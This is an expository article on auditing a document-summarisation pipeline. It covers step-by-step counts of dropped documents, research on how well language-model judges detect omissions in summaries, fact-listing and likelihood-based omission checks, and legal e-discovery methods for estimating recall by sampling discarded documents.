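The first count has to come from outside the collector, since a collector that misses a page can't count it. Many news sites publish a machine-readable list of their recent articles, and official gazettes and courts often number their documents in order. If the collector has gazette notices 811, 812 and 814, either it missed 813 or the gazette never issued it. A notice missing from the end of the sequence leaves no gap, so the analyst also needs the latest number or the day's total from the gazette.

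After that, the collector should give each document its own number before doing anything else with it. Suppose the sources' own lists show 10,000 new documents on Tuesday, and the analyst's engineers draw up this account (the figures are invented):

| Step | In | Passed on | Excluded with a reason | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 10,000 | 9,500 | 460 | 40 |
| Removing duplicates | 9,500 | 7,900 | 1,600 | 0 |
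| Filtering | 7,900 | 400 | 7,388 | 112 |
| Retrieval | 400 | 60 | 340 | 0 |
| Writing | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0 |

Of the 10,000 documents, the brief cites 45, the pipeline excluded 9,803 for recorded reasons, and 152 are unaccounted for. The 40 missing at collection never received a number, so the engineers have to identify them by comparing web addresses with the publishers' lists. The engineers look up the 112 lost at the filter by number and find that they all came from two local newspapers whose text encoding crashed the filter.

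Those 112 documents are only 1.4% of what entered the filter, but if the two newspapers published 118 documents between them that day, the filter lost 95% of their output. The engineers should therefore break the account down by source as well as by step.

An unexplained difference can come from a fault in the log rather than a lost document. This is the case when a document reached the next step but has no log entry, as in Jing's tests. Errors can also cancel out. If the filter loses 30 documents and logs 30 others twice, the totals still balance. Comparing the lists of document numbers catches this and takes almost no extra computation.

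All the counts must use the same unit, but retrieval usually works with passages rather than documents. If the pipeline cuts 400 documents into 6,000 passages and picks 90, the engineers need to trace those 90 back to their documents before comparing the totals. The last row is also less informative than the others. A model that writes a brief gives no reasons for what it leaves out, so the software can record only that the brief didn't cite 15 of the documents. The brief may also omit the most important fact from a document it does cite.

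### Giving every dropped document a reason

Systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a scientific or medical question, have published accounts like this for years. Many follow a reporting guideline called PRISMA, whose flow diagram starts with the number of records the search found. It then shows how many duplicates were removed, how many records were rejected on title and abstract, how many reports the reviewers couldn't obtain, and how many they excluded after a full reading. The 2020 version also has a place for records that software excluded.

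PRISMA's diagram breaks down the reasons only for reports that reviewers assessed in full, presumably because writing a reason for thousands of rejected titles would take people too long. Software has no such difficulty. It has already applied some rule to each document, so it can store the rule with the document's number:

| Number | Document | Step | Reason | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41207 | Ministry contracts | Collection | File type not accepted | CSV |
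| 43910 | Newspaper article | Removing duplicates | Reprint | Same text as 43122 |
| 44518 | Budget report | Filtering | Score below threshold | 0.008; threshold 0.010; filter version 12 |

The engineers can search this exclusion record for patterns, such as a rule that removes documents from only one newspaper. If the pipeline passes links like the one in the reprint's entry to the writing model, the model can count five copies of an agency story as one source. The version number shows which documents to run again if the engineers later find a fault in version 12 of the filter.

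The engineers could hash-chain the exclusion record and send the analyst the latest hash and the number of entries each evening. She could then be fairly sure, when she inspects Tuesday's record next month, that nobody has changed it. She still wouldn't know whether the filter's decisions were right. The budget report's entry is accurate and gives a proper reason for excluding it, but the report contained the paragraph about the new garrison. Somebody has to read some of the discarded documents to discover that.

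## Checking a summary against its source

The exclusion record explains why the pipeline dropped each document, but it doesn't show which facts the writing model left out of the brief when it used a document. Finding those facts requires comparing the brief with its sources. The analyst built the pipeline to avoid reading the sources, so the obvious shortcut is to give both texts to an LLM judge, a second language model that evaluates the first one's output, and ask whether anything is missing.

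The literal answer to that question is always yes, because every summary leaves something out, so the judge has to guess which omissions count. The judge also has nothing to start from, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find missing text when they didn't have to decide what was important. Each model was given a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and was asked to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tests used poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, far fewer than the models could accept.

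The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall here is the share of the deleted lines that the model listed, and precision is the share of the listed lines that really were deleted. Suppose a 200-line poem has lost 20 lines, and the model lists 30 lines, 15 of them correctly. Its recall is 0.75, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6. A model that listed all 200 lines would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 0.18.

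The table shows F1 for six of the 14 models:

| Model | Average | Code changes | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 30.9% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 40.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| o3-mini | 60.7% | 38.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 58.7% |
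| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% | 21.9% |

Gemini's average of 71.2% was the best of any model, on a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly.

Models were far better at finding added lines than deleted ones. The researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes, at the same rate as the deletions, and the three models they tested all scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores for deleted lines were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in code even to someone who hasn't seen the original. Inserting lines that resembled the rest would have been a fairer test.

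Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism nearly all large language models use to relate one part of a text to another. For each position in the text, the model computes a query, compares it with a key from each position it can access, and draws most heavily on the positions whose keys match best. The model can find an added line this way because the line has keys, but a deleted line has no positions in the shorter version, and so no keys for a query to match.

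To test the attention hypothesis, the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of underscores. F1 rose by a relative 35.7% on average across the two markers. The worded marker worked better, raising F1 from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. Markers also aren't a remedy, since nobody can mark the gaps in a brief without already knowing where they are.

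Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem because the analyst most needs to catch a single fact missing from an otherwise good brief. Letting Claude and Gemini reason before answering raised their scores by only 7.9%, while adding about 8,000 tokens of reasoning per test, nearly three times the length of the average document. The researchers suspect that the models were trying to reconstruct the original.

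These models date from 2025 or earlier. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists the same leaders, so it offers no scores for models released in 2026. Current models probably do better at a task this mechanical. A reproduction in *Croissant Tasks* (2026) suggests that a low F1 on the code changes doesn't necessarily mean a model misses the deletions. With a generic prompt, the model in that test found about 93% of the deleted lines, but it listed 26 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. With the benchmark's original prompt, which directs attention to the changed lines, it listed 13. A checker like this notices omissions, but the user has to sort through mostly false alarms to find them.

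### LLM judges and clinical notes

A real summary rewords its source and rightly leaves out most of it, so checking one should be harder than finding deleted lines. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study from August 2026, tested this on notes of medical consultations. Hospitals and surgeries use AI scribes to draft such notes, and an LLM judge can check each draft against the transcript. Its lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the team recommends a method it designed. The team has released its test notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

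The researchers audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections. By their standards, every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, so they couldn't use existing notes as an answer key. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one known error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. The main results exclude five of the omission pairs because an earlier experiment had used those consultations.

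They tried eight versions of a judge, which combined three choices. The judge checked only for unsupported statements, or also for missing information. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. And the researchers asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers. They measured how well each version could tell the two notes in a pair apart:

$$D = P(\text{flawed note scores lower}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both score the same})$$

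A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The version that scored lowest on omissions did no better than guessing, even though it was given both notes.

In practice, the judge has no clean copy for comparison and has to assess a single note on its own. The best yes-or-no version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the clean ones. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

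Changing the wording of the prompt did little. Deleting the instruction that told one judge not to flag missing information didn't help. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms still at 12.1%. In a separate test on medical texts, some with wrong statements but none with omissions, asking a judge to check for completeness made it flag more texts whether or not they were flawed. The share flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8% for flawed texts and from 52.8% to 72.9% for correct ones. An automated search for better prompts also produced no gain that carried over to new notes.

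More reasoning raised one judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but the judge also got better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced their GPT-family judge with a Gemini one. Composo has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail, but other researchers have found something similar. The study cites DeLucia and colleagues (2026), whose judges did little better than chance at deciding whether medical chatbots' answers were complete.

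### How physicians compare

Physicians reviewing a draft don't seem to have the same particular difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They missed most of the errors, but caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

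This is only an indirect comparison, because the physicians read different texts and didn't have the source document. They may have relied on knowing what such a message should contain. People without that knowledge might do worse, and even the experienced mechanics in the fault-tree experiment underestimated how much was missing. Other published figures for human reviewers range up to 92%, mostly on easier tasks.

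### Listing the facts first

A judge is better at finding omissions if it first lists the facts in the source, then looks for each one in the summary. This replaces the open question of what the summary left out with a closed question about each fact. The judge then has something definite to check, as it does when it looks for false statements.

Suppose the analyst wants warning of an attack, and one of her sources is this invented article:

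> The army will hold an exercise near the border from 3 to 14 March, a spokesman said on Monday. Fuel deliveries to two of the five border garrisons rose in February, according to customs records. A nurse said soldiers had put up tents with about 60 beds behind the eastern garrison. Saturday's market will move to the stadium car park.

The writing model turns it into one sentence: "The army will hold an exercise near the border in March, and fuel deliveries to the garrisons have risen." A fact-listing check would then take four steps.

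1. **Extract.** A model lists the facts in the article, one per line, each with the words that support it. It doesn't see the brief at this stage, so the brief's gaps can't influence the list.
2. **Rank.** The model grades each fact by how much it matters for the stated purpose.
3. **Check.** For each fact, a model answers a closed question, such as "Does the brief state that soldiers have put up tents with beds?"
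4. **Report.** The program shows the analyst any important fact that is missing, with the sentence it came from.

The results might look like this:

| Fact | Importance | In the brief? |
|---|---|---|
| The army has announced an exercise near the border | Critical | Yes |
| The exercise runs from 3 to 14 March | Supporting | Partly |
| Fuel deliveries rose in February | Critical | Yes |
| The rise affected only two of the five garrisons | Supporting | No |
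| Soldiers have put up tents with about 60 beds | Critical | No |
| Saturday's market will move | Peripheral | No |

The program reports the tents, which the brief left out, but not the market. The tents may be a field hospital, which would make them the only item here that could help the analyst tell preparation for an attack from an exercise. The brief's single sentence gave her no reason to ask about them.

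If the first step leaves a fact off the list, no later step can check it. The researchers in the clinical study tested their extraction on consultations for which people had already listed the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650. That result covers only the 27 of 30 consultations whose extracted lists passed an automated review. The extracted lists were also long, averaging 42 required facts where people had listed 24. Making a list from one document at a time can also miss a fact's importance, because some facts matter only in combination. The haulage firm's change of name would look peripheral to a checker that had read the article reporting it but not the fuel contract.

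### How well fact listing works

The clinical study tested two forms of the method. The first was a pipeline with separate calls to extract the facts, grade them and check each one. It flagged a note if any fact it had graded critical was missing. The second was a single call with a long prompt instructing the judge to list the facts, check them and give a score out of 10. The researchers counted any score below 10 as a flag and took the majority of three runs. An automated search produced this prompt, but the prompt became useful only when the researchers let the judge reason.

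| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Best ordinary judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-listing pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact-listing in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call found significantly more omissions and cost about a tenth as much, at $0.046 per note compared with $0.45. But it outputs only a number, while the pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the transcript. The pipeline also raised fewer false alarms, on 3 of 112 clean notes compared with 7 of the same notes for the single call, though this difference is less certain because the counts are so small. Both methods did better on omissions that the benchmark graded critical, where the pipeline found 39.7% and the single call 58.9%.

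These rates are still low for a safety check. Suppose one note in ten has an omission, and the pipeline checks 1,000 notes. It flags about 25 of the 100 flawed notes and 24 of the 900 clean ones, so half of its flags are right, compared with about 13% for the best yes-or-no judge. A flag is therefore a good reason for the analyst to look again. But 75 of the roughly 950 notes that pass still have an omission, so a pass lowers the chance of an omission only from 10% to about 8%.

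Most of the improvement came from asking about each fact separately. Giving an ordinary judge the fact list but still asking for one overall score raised discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into a single score loses much of the gain, because one missing fact in a list of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. At the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, averaging detected 7.6% of omissions and the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

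The pipeline may do well because it works the way the researchers built their test, by listing facts from transcripts. A simpler fact-listing recipe, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, told the pairs apart about as well, which partly answers this objection. The researchers also report that a physician sided with the pipeline in all ten of its disagreements with the best ordinary judge. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, but was Fox, the lead author, rather than someone independent of the study.

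A harder test used 261 notes written by commercial scribes. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, and the single call flagged 85.1%. False alarms also rose, to 22.4% and 44.2%, because real notes leave out many things that nobody would call an error or that the earlier reviewers had missed. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single call, it detected 32.2% of the flawed notes with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone who uses these methods on their own summaries will have to reset the thresholds, which requires a set of summaries that people have already checked.

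The pipeline was also poor at detecting added or altered facts, with a discrimination of 0.66, since an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list. A team using it would need a separate check for false statements.

### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods failed when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only the main statement. For example, a patient's allergy might disappear from the history, where a doctor would look for it, but still be mentioned in the plan. Of 57 such pairs, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four (7.0%), close to its rate of false alarms.

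Whether this counts as a failure depends on how people read the note. The fact is still there, so a judge that answers "present" is correct, and someone who reads to the end will probably find it. But in 55 of the 61 cases across the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, and a doctor in a hurry may read only one section. Someone reading the analyst's brief could miss the tents in the same way if the summary at the top leaves them out and a paragraph on page three mentions "the new beds" in passing.

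The researchers suggest checking each section separately to see whether the fact appears under the heading where a reader would expect it. They haven't tested this.

### Who decides what is important

The pipeline's rule works only if the grades are sensible, and different models grade importance differently unless they are given written criteria. When two successive models from one family graded the same 171 items from the consultations, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.177, barely above chance. One model graded 52 items as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

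The researchers then wrote a rubric, a set of grading rules that asks three questions in order:

- Would a competent doctor plausibly do something different if the note had this error? If so, the fact is critical.
- Would the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk, as a missing allergy would? If so, the fact is also critical.
- Would it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting, and otherwise it is peripheral.

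A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one. Using the rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 items. This isn't directly comparable with the original 0.177, because both the models and the items changed. On a harder comparison, closer to the original, agreement using the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, still well above 0.177.

Two models can agree on their grades and still both be wrong, because they can apply the same rubric consistently and both be too strict. The rubric raised one model's share of critical grades from 51% to 64%. Fox regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags and at first thought only one was critical. After reviewing the context, Fox judged six critical and all ten medically relevant. A clinician from outside the team gave the same grade as the rubric for 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away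 for the other three. That is encouraging, but 12 findings are too few to show much.

The cut-off also has a large effect. If the pipeline flagged missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it would catch 59.0% of the omissions but also flag 35.7% of the clean notes.

The analyst could adapt the rubric by replacing the doctor with her own reader. For each fact, she would first ask whether an official relying on the brief would act differently if the fact were missing. As with the bread prices earlier, the same fact could then get different grades in briefs with different purposes. She should write the rubric before she sees the brief, and ask someone who uses the briefs to grade a few facts independently. If the two often disagree, the problem is in the stated purpose, and a better model won't fix it.

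### Learning importance from old summaries

Lin and colleagues avoid writing a rubric. Their system, OmitEHR, uses the model described earlier, which learned from old summaries what doctors tend to include. It keeps the 100 sentences that this model ranks highest in the notes from a new admission, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. If $S$ is the set of source sentences and $\hat{B}$ the summary, the candidate omissions are

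$$O(\hat{B}) = \text{Top}_{100}(S) \cap \{s \in S : s \text{ is not covered by } \hat{B}\}$$

The language model makes at most 100 checks, however long the patient's record is, so checking a summary costs between $0.03 and $0.13 and takes under 20 seconds. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence costs about six times as much.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 25 admissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system without knowing which system had produced them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 from the system that used a language model throughout. "At least one" is a generous standard, and each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context that may have made it more convincing. The review also can't show how many omissions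 both systems missed. In the held-out admissions, about 220 sentences per admission counted as worth including, so even a perfect ranking would cut off more than half of them at 100. (Many of those sentences are only indirectly related to the summary, and some are duplicates.)

Old summaries probably often have gaps that OmitEHR could inherit, judging by the 98 clinician-written notes in the other study. In the larger of its two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Gaps that vary from doctor to doctor should do little harm, because the model learns from thousands of summaries and a fact that most doctors include will still score highly. Gaps that the doctors share are more dangerous. If her predecessors never used the local press in their briefs, a model that learned from those briefs would rank local reports low, and she would get no warning when the new briefs left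 them out. The model would have a similar problem with unprecedented events. For example, briefs from a decade when the border was quiet would rarely mention field hospitals.

### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method that Karkehabadi and colleagues propose, changes one fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. It doesn't ask the model for an opinion. In the schools example mentioned earlier, it changes only "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds". A summary that includes the original figure no longer fits the source, so its probability should fall. A summary that says only "a large share" fits both versions about equally well.

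To calculate this, a language model reads the source $X$ and then the finished summary, whose tokens are $s_1$ to $s_T$. At each token, it reports the probability it would have given to that token as the next one. The method averages the logarithms:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

It then repeats the calculation with the altered source $X'$ and takes the difference:

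$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

A large positive $\Delta$ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a value near zero suggests that it doesn't. Suppose the summary has 20 tokens, and the change lowers the probability of one of them from 0.60 to 0.05 while the others stay the same. Then $\Delta$ is $\ln(12)/20$, or about 0.12. In a 400-token summary, the same drop would give only 0.006, so a fact may be harder to detect in a long summary.

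The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. Guessing gives 0.5. With up to three replacements for each fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on which of four small open models did the calculation. The best method that only compared the texts scored 0.640.

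Two controls suggest that the score depends on the chosen fact. When the researchers mixed up the replacements so they no longer matched the facts, AUROC with one replacement per fact fell from 0.713–0.779 to about 0.54. Deleting an unrelated part of the source gave results close to chance, while deleting the fact itself worked about as well as replacing it.

The results were much less favourable in a third control, in which the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning. Rewording shouldn't affect a true measure of coverage, but it changed the likelihoods. After the researchers subtracted this effect, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 on the 76 pairs with usable rewordings. Much of the original result therefore came from the summary sharing words with the source. A summary that conveys a fact in its own words, as good summaries often do, could look as if it had left the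 fact out.

The method also needs plausible replacements for each fact, and token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. It could supplement a fact-listing check by testing the few critical facts identified in that check.

### A cheap check with word embeddings

EmbedKDECheck needs neither a language model nor a list of facts. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, designed it for French hospitals, whose privacy rules often prevent them from sending records to outside providers. It runs on an ordinary processor. The program turns each word of the report and the summary into an embedding, then estimates how densely the summary's $n$ words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ fill the space around any point $x$:

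$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

$K_h$ is a bell-shaped curve of width $h$, so each summary word adds density near itself. A word from the report in a low-density area has nothing similar in the summary. In the researchers' example, a report says that a patient had a hepatectomy, the removal of part of the liver, and no infection afterwards. The summary says only that the patient had surgery, so "hepatectomy" and "infection" get high omission scores.

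The program's F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.80 for two methods that prompted GPT-4. Those two caught 99% of the flawed summaries but also flagged many complete ones. But the flawed summaries were easy to recognise, because the researchers had removed about half of each report's sentences before having GPT-4 summarise the rest. When Karkehabadi and colleagues tried their own English version on summaries that lacked a single fact, its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. This is probably because a phrase like "a large share" is so close to "three quarters" that replacing the figure leaves no gap for the method to detect. The method may still help catch a brief that has lost a whole section.

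## Estimating what a filter discarded

Comparing the brief with its sources can't reveal what was in the documents the filter rejected. The analyst can't read thousands of those a day, but she can read a random sample and estimate from it how many of the rest are relevant. Lawyers have used this method for over a decade, because a company that hands over documents in a lawsuit may have to show that its search was adequate.

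### The elusion test

In an elusion test, people judge a random sample of the discard pile. The share of the sample that they find relevant is an estimate of the elusion rate, the share of the whole discard pile that is relevant. Let $D$ be the number of discarded documents, $n$ the size of the sample, $x$ the number of relevant documents in it and $F$ the number of relevant documents that the filter kept. Then

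$$\text{elusion} = \frac{x}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{F}{F + D \cdot x/n}$$

As the Biomet lawsuit showed, a low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. Of a million documents, 100,000 are relevant. The software selects 55,000 of the relevant ones and leaves the other 45,000 in a discard pile of 900,000. The elusion rate is 5%, but recall is 55%.

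The test is weakest when the sample contains nothing relevant. Suppose a filter keeps 80 relevant documents and discards 9,000, and the analyst finds none that is relevant in a sample of 300 discards. The formula gives a recall of 100%, but she may have been lucky. If the true elusion rate is $e$, the chance of drawing no relevant documents is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible:

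$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 300, it gives an upper limit of 1%, or 90 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 47% (80/170) to 100%.

A larger sample gives a better guarantee, but the cost rises quickly:

| Discards read, none relevant | Highest plausible elusion rate | Documents missed, at most | Recall, at least |
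|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 47% |
| 900 | 0.33% | 30 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 90% |

The result in the last row is also hard to achieve. If the filter had missed nine documents, a sample of 3,000 would contain three of them on average, so only a nearly perfect filter is likely to produce a sample of that size with no missed documents.

When reviewers find a few relevant documents in a sample of the discards, the range of plausible recall is still wide. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and reviewers find ten relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 discards. Estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if the total of 10,000 were exact, when it was estimated from an earlier sample.

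The reliability of the estimate also depends on the formula used to calculate the confidence interval. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that the normal approximation, then the usual method, was unreliable in many circumstances. When an elusion sample contains no relevant documents, this method gives a margin of error of zero, even though a sample of 300 could have missed relevant documents that the filter discarded. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately sampling can measure recall.

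The analyst can't estimate recall precisely from a single day's documents because too few of them are relevant. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 20 in every 10,000 documents are relevant, she would have to read about 192,500 to find that many, which is everything available over about 19 days.

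She can get a better estimate by pooling small samples. Suppose she reads 300 discards a day for 30 days, while the filter keeps 17 relevant documents a day and discards 9,600 documents a day. If none of the 9,000 discards she reads is relevant, the filter probably missed at most 96 relevant documents in the month. It kept 510, so its recall was probably at least 84%. This monthly average could hide a week in which the filter was broken.

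### Choosing which discards to read

Stratified sampling divides the discard pile into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. If group $h$ contains $D_h$ documents and the analyst finds $x_h$ relevant ones in a sample of $n_h$, the estimated number of missed documents is

$$\sum_h D_h \, \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

This helps when she has a good idea of where the missed documents are. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 discards scored just below the filter's threshold and contain 80 relevant documents, while the other 8,000 contain ten. With a simple random sample of 300, her estimate of how many relevant documents were missed would typically be off by about 50 from the true total of 90. If she instead sampled 150 at random from each group, the typical error would fall to about 30 for the same amount of reading.

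But if she finds nothing relevant, the stratified sample gives her a weaker guarantee. She has read only 150 of the 8,000 low-scoring discards, so by the rule of three that group could contain 160 relevant documents. Recall could then be as low as 33%, compared with 47% for the simple sample.

Grouping discards by source can reveal selective omission. Suppose 300 of the 9,000 discards come from the local press, and nine of those are relevant. A simple random sample of 300 from the whole pile has only a 26% chance of including any of the nine. If the analyst reads all 300 local discards, she will see all nine. Ahmadia and colleagues consider simple random sampling sufficient for most lawsuits and would reserve stratified sampling for cases with a specific reason to think that groups differ. The analyst has such a reason, because filters can treat local and international reports differently.

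### Mistakes by human reviewers

These calculations assume that the reader recognises every relevant document in the sample. In an experiment Grossman and Cormack published in 2011, human reviewers' recall ranged from about 25% to 80% and averaged 59%. If the analyst recognises 60% of relevant documents, finding none in her sample of 300 rules out only elusion rates above 1.7%. The filter could have missed 150 relevant documents, which would put its recall at 35%.

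False alarms also inflate the estimate. If she wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant, she will mark about three in a sample of 300 and conclude that the filter missed about 90 documents, even if it missed none. Someone should therefore reread each document she marks as relevant.

People may also judge documents differently when they know the filter rejected all of them. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) says recall estimates are valid only when the relevance judgments are independent, which they seldom are in lawsuits. It proposes mixing blind judgments into the review. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiding the earlier decisions at first, then letting the judges reconsider any disagreements and logging every change. The analyst could mix discarded and kept documents and give them to a colleague without saying which are which.

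In legal review, human mistakes can also put relevant documents where an elusion test doesn't look. Typically, software ranks the documents, people read and mark those at the top, and the software uses their decisions to update the ranking. An elusion test samples only the documents that nobody had read when the review stopped. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by an association for e-discovery specialists, illustrates the problem with an invented review of five million documents:

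| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last sample and assumes that the reviewers' decisions were correct. It gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

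The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but he cites measurements. A 2024 study by O'Halloran, Grossman and three colleagues compared the two methods on a real review. In the five instances the article lists, the elusion-based estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points too high. The largest gap was between 91% and 55%.

A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found an equally large gap. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a team of 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Their elusion sample contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had marked them. The team's recall, measured against his judgments, was 64%. A generative AI tool that reviewed the same documents had a recall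 of 88%, though it produced more false alarms. The expert marked only 73 documents as relevant, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The expert's judgments weren't fully reliable either. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning for some documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten. If he was right to do so, he had at first found no more than 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%. Cameron notes that the AI may have persuaded him to accept documents that weren't relevant, since no second expert checked the changes. No one tested whether he could also have been persuaded to reject documents he had accepted.

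The analyst can avoid part of this problem by sampling from everything collected, so that her sample also includes documents that the filter kept and a later step lost. But she would need a much larger sample to learn as much about the filter.

### What courts accept

Some US courts now require more than an elusion test. In a 2024 order in the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court rejected Uber's proposal to use only an elusion sample. It required samples from the three groups in the table above, with the same sample sizes. That design comes from a 2018 order in a price-fixing case over chicken.

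eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports a similar order in a lawsuit over insulin prices. Express Scripts, which manages prescription benefits, proposed a test that excluded documents its staff had already checked for quality. The judge was concerned that this would make the recall figure unreliable and ordered a sample from the full set of documents. She accepted the company's promise to aim for a recall of 70% or higher, and left the two sides to discuss later whether the result was adequate.

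At 70% recall, the analyst would miss six of her twenty relevant documents. Courts can accept that level because, as Ahmadia and colleagues explain, the federal rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and the right level of recall depends on what is at stake. If she has to warn of an attack, she probably needs a higher target than most civil lawsuits do.

The law is unsettled. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in July, the parties to the Zelis litigation were still arguing about how to validate a software-assisted review. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) said in January that no legal authority had yet declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents a company must hand over.

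### When to stop reading

When people read documents in order of rank, the discard pile is whatever they haven't read when they stop. In the insulin case, the plaintiffs wanted to pause and test the results once successive batches contained no more than 10% relevant documents. The judge preferred to let the stopping point depend on how the review went. A 10% rule would work badly for the analyst in the earlier filter example, because the best setting there kept 18 of her 20 relevant documents with a precision of only 4.3%.

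*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a rule that stops after $2399 + 1.2R$ documents, where $R$ is the number of relevant ones found so far. The figure 2,399 comes from elusion testing, where a sample of that size is enough to estimate any elusion rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. For the 9,000 discards in the example, that margin is 180 documents, more than twice the 80 that the filter kept.

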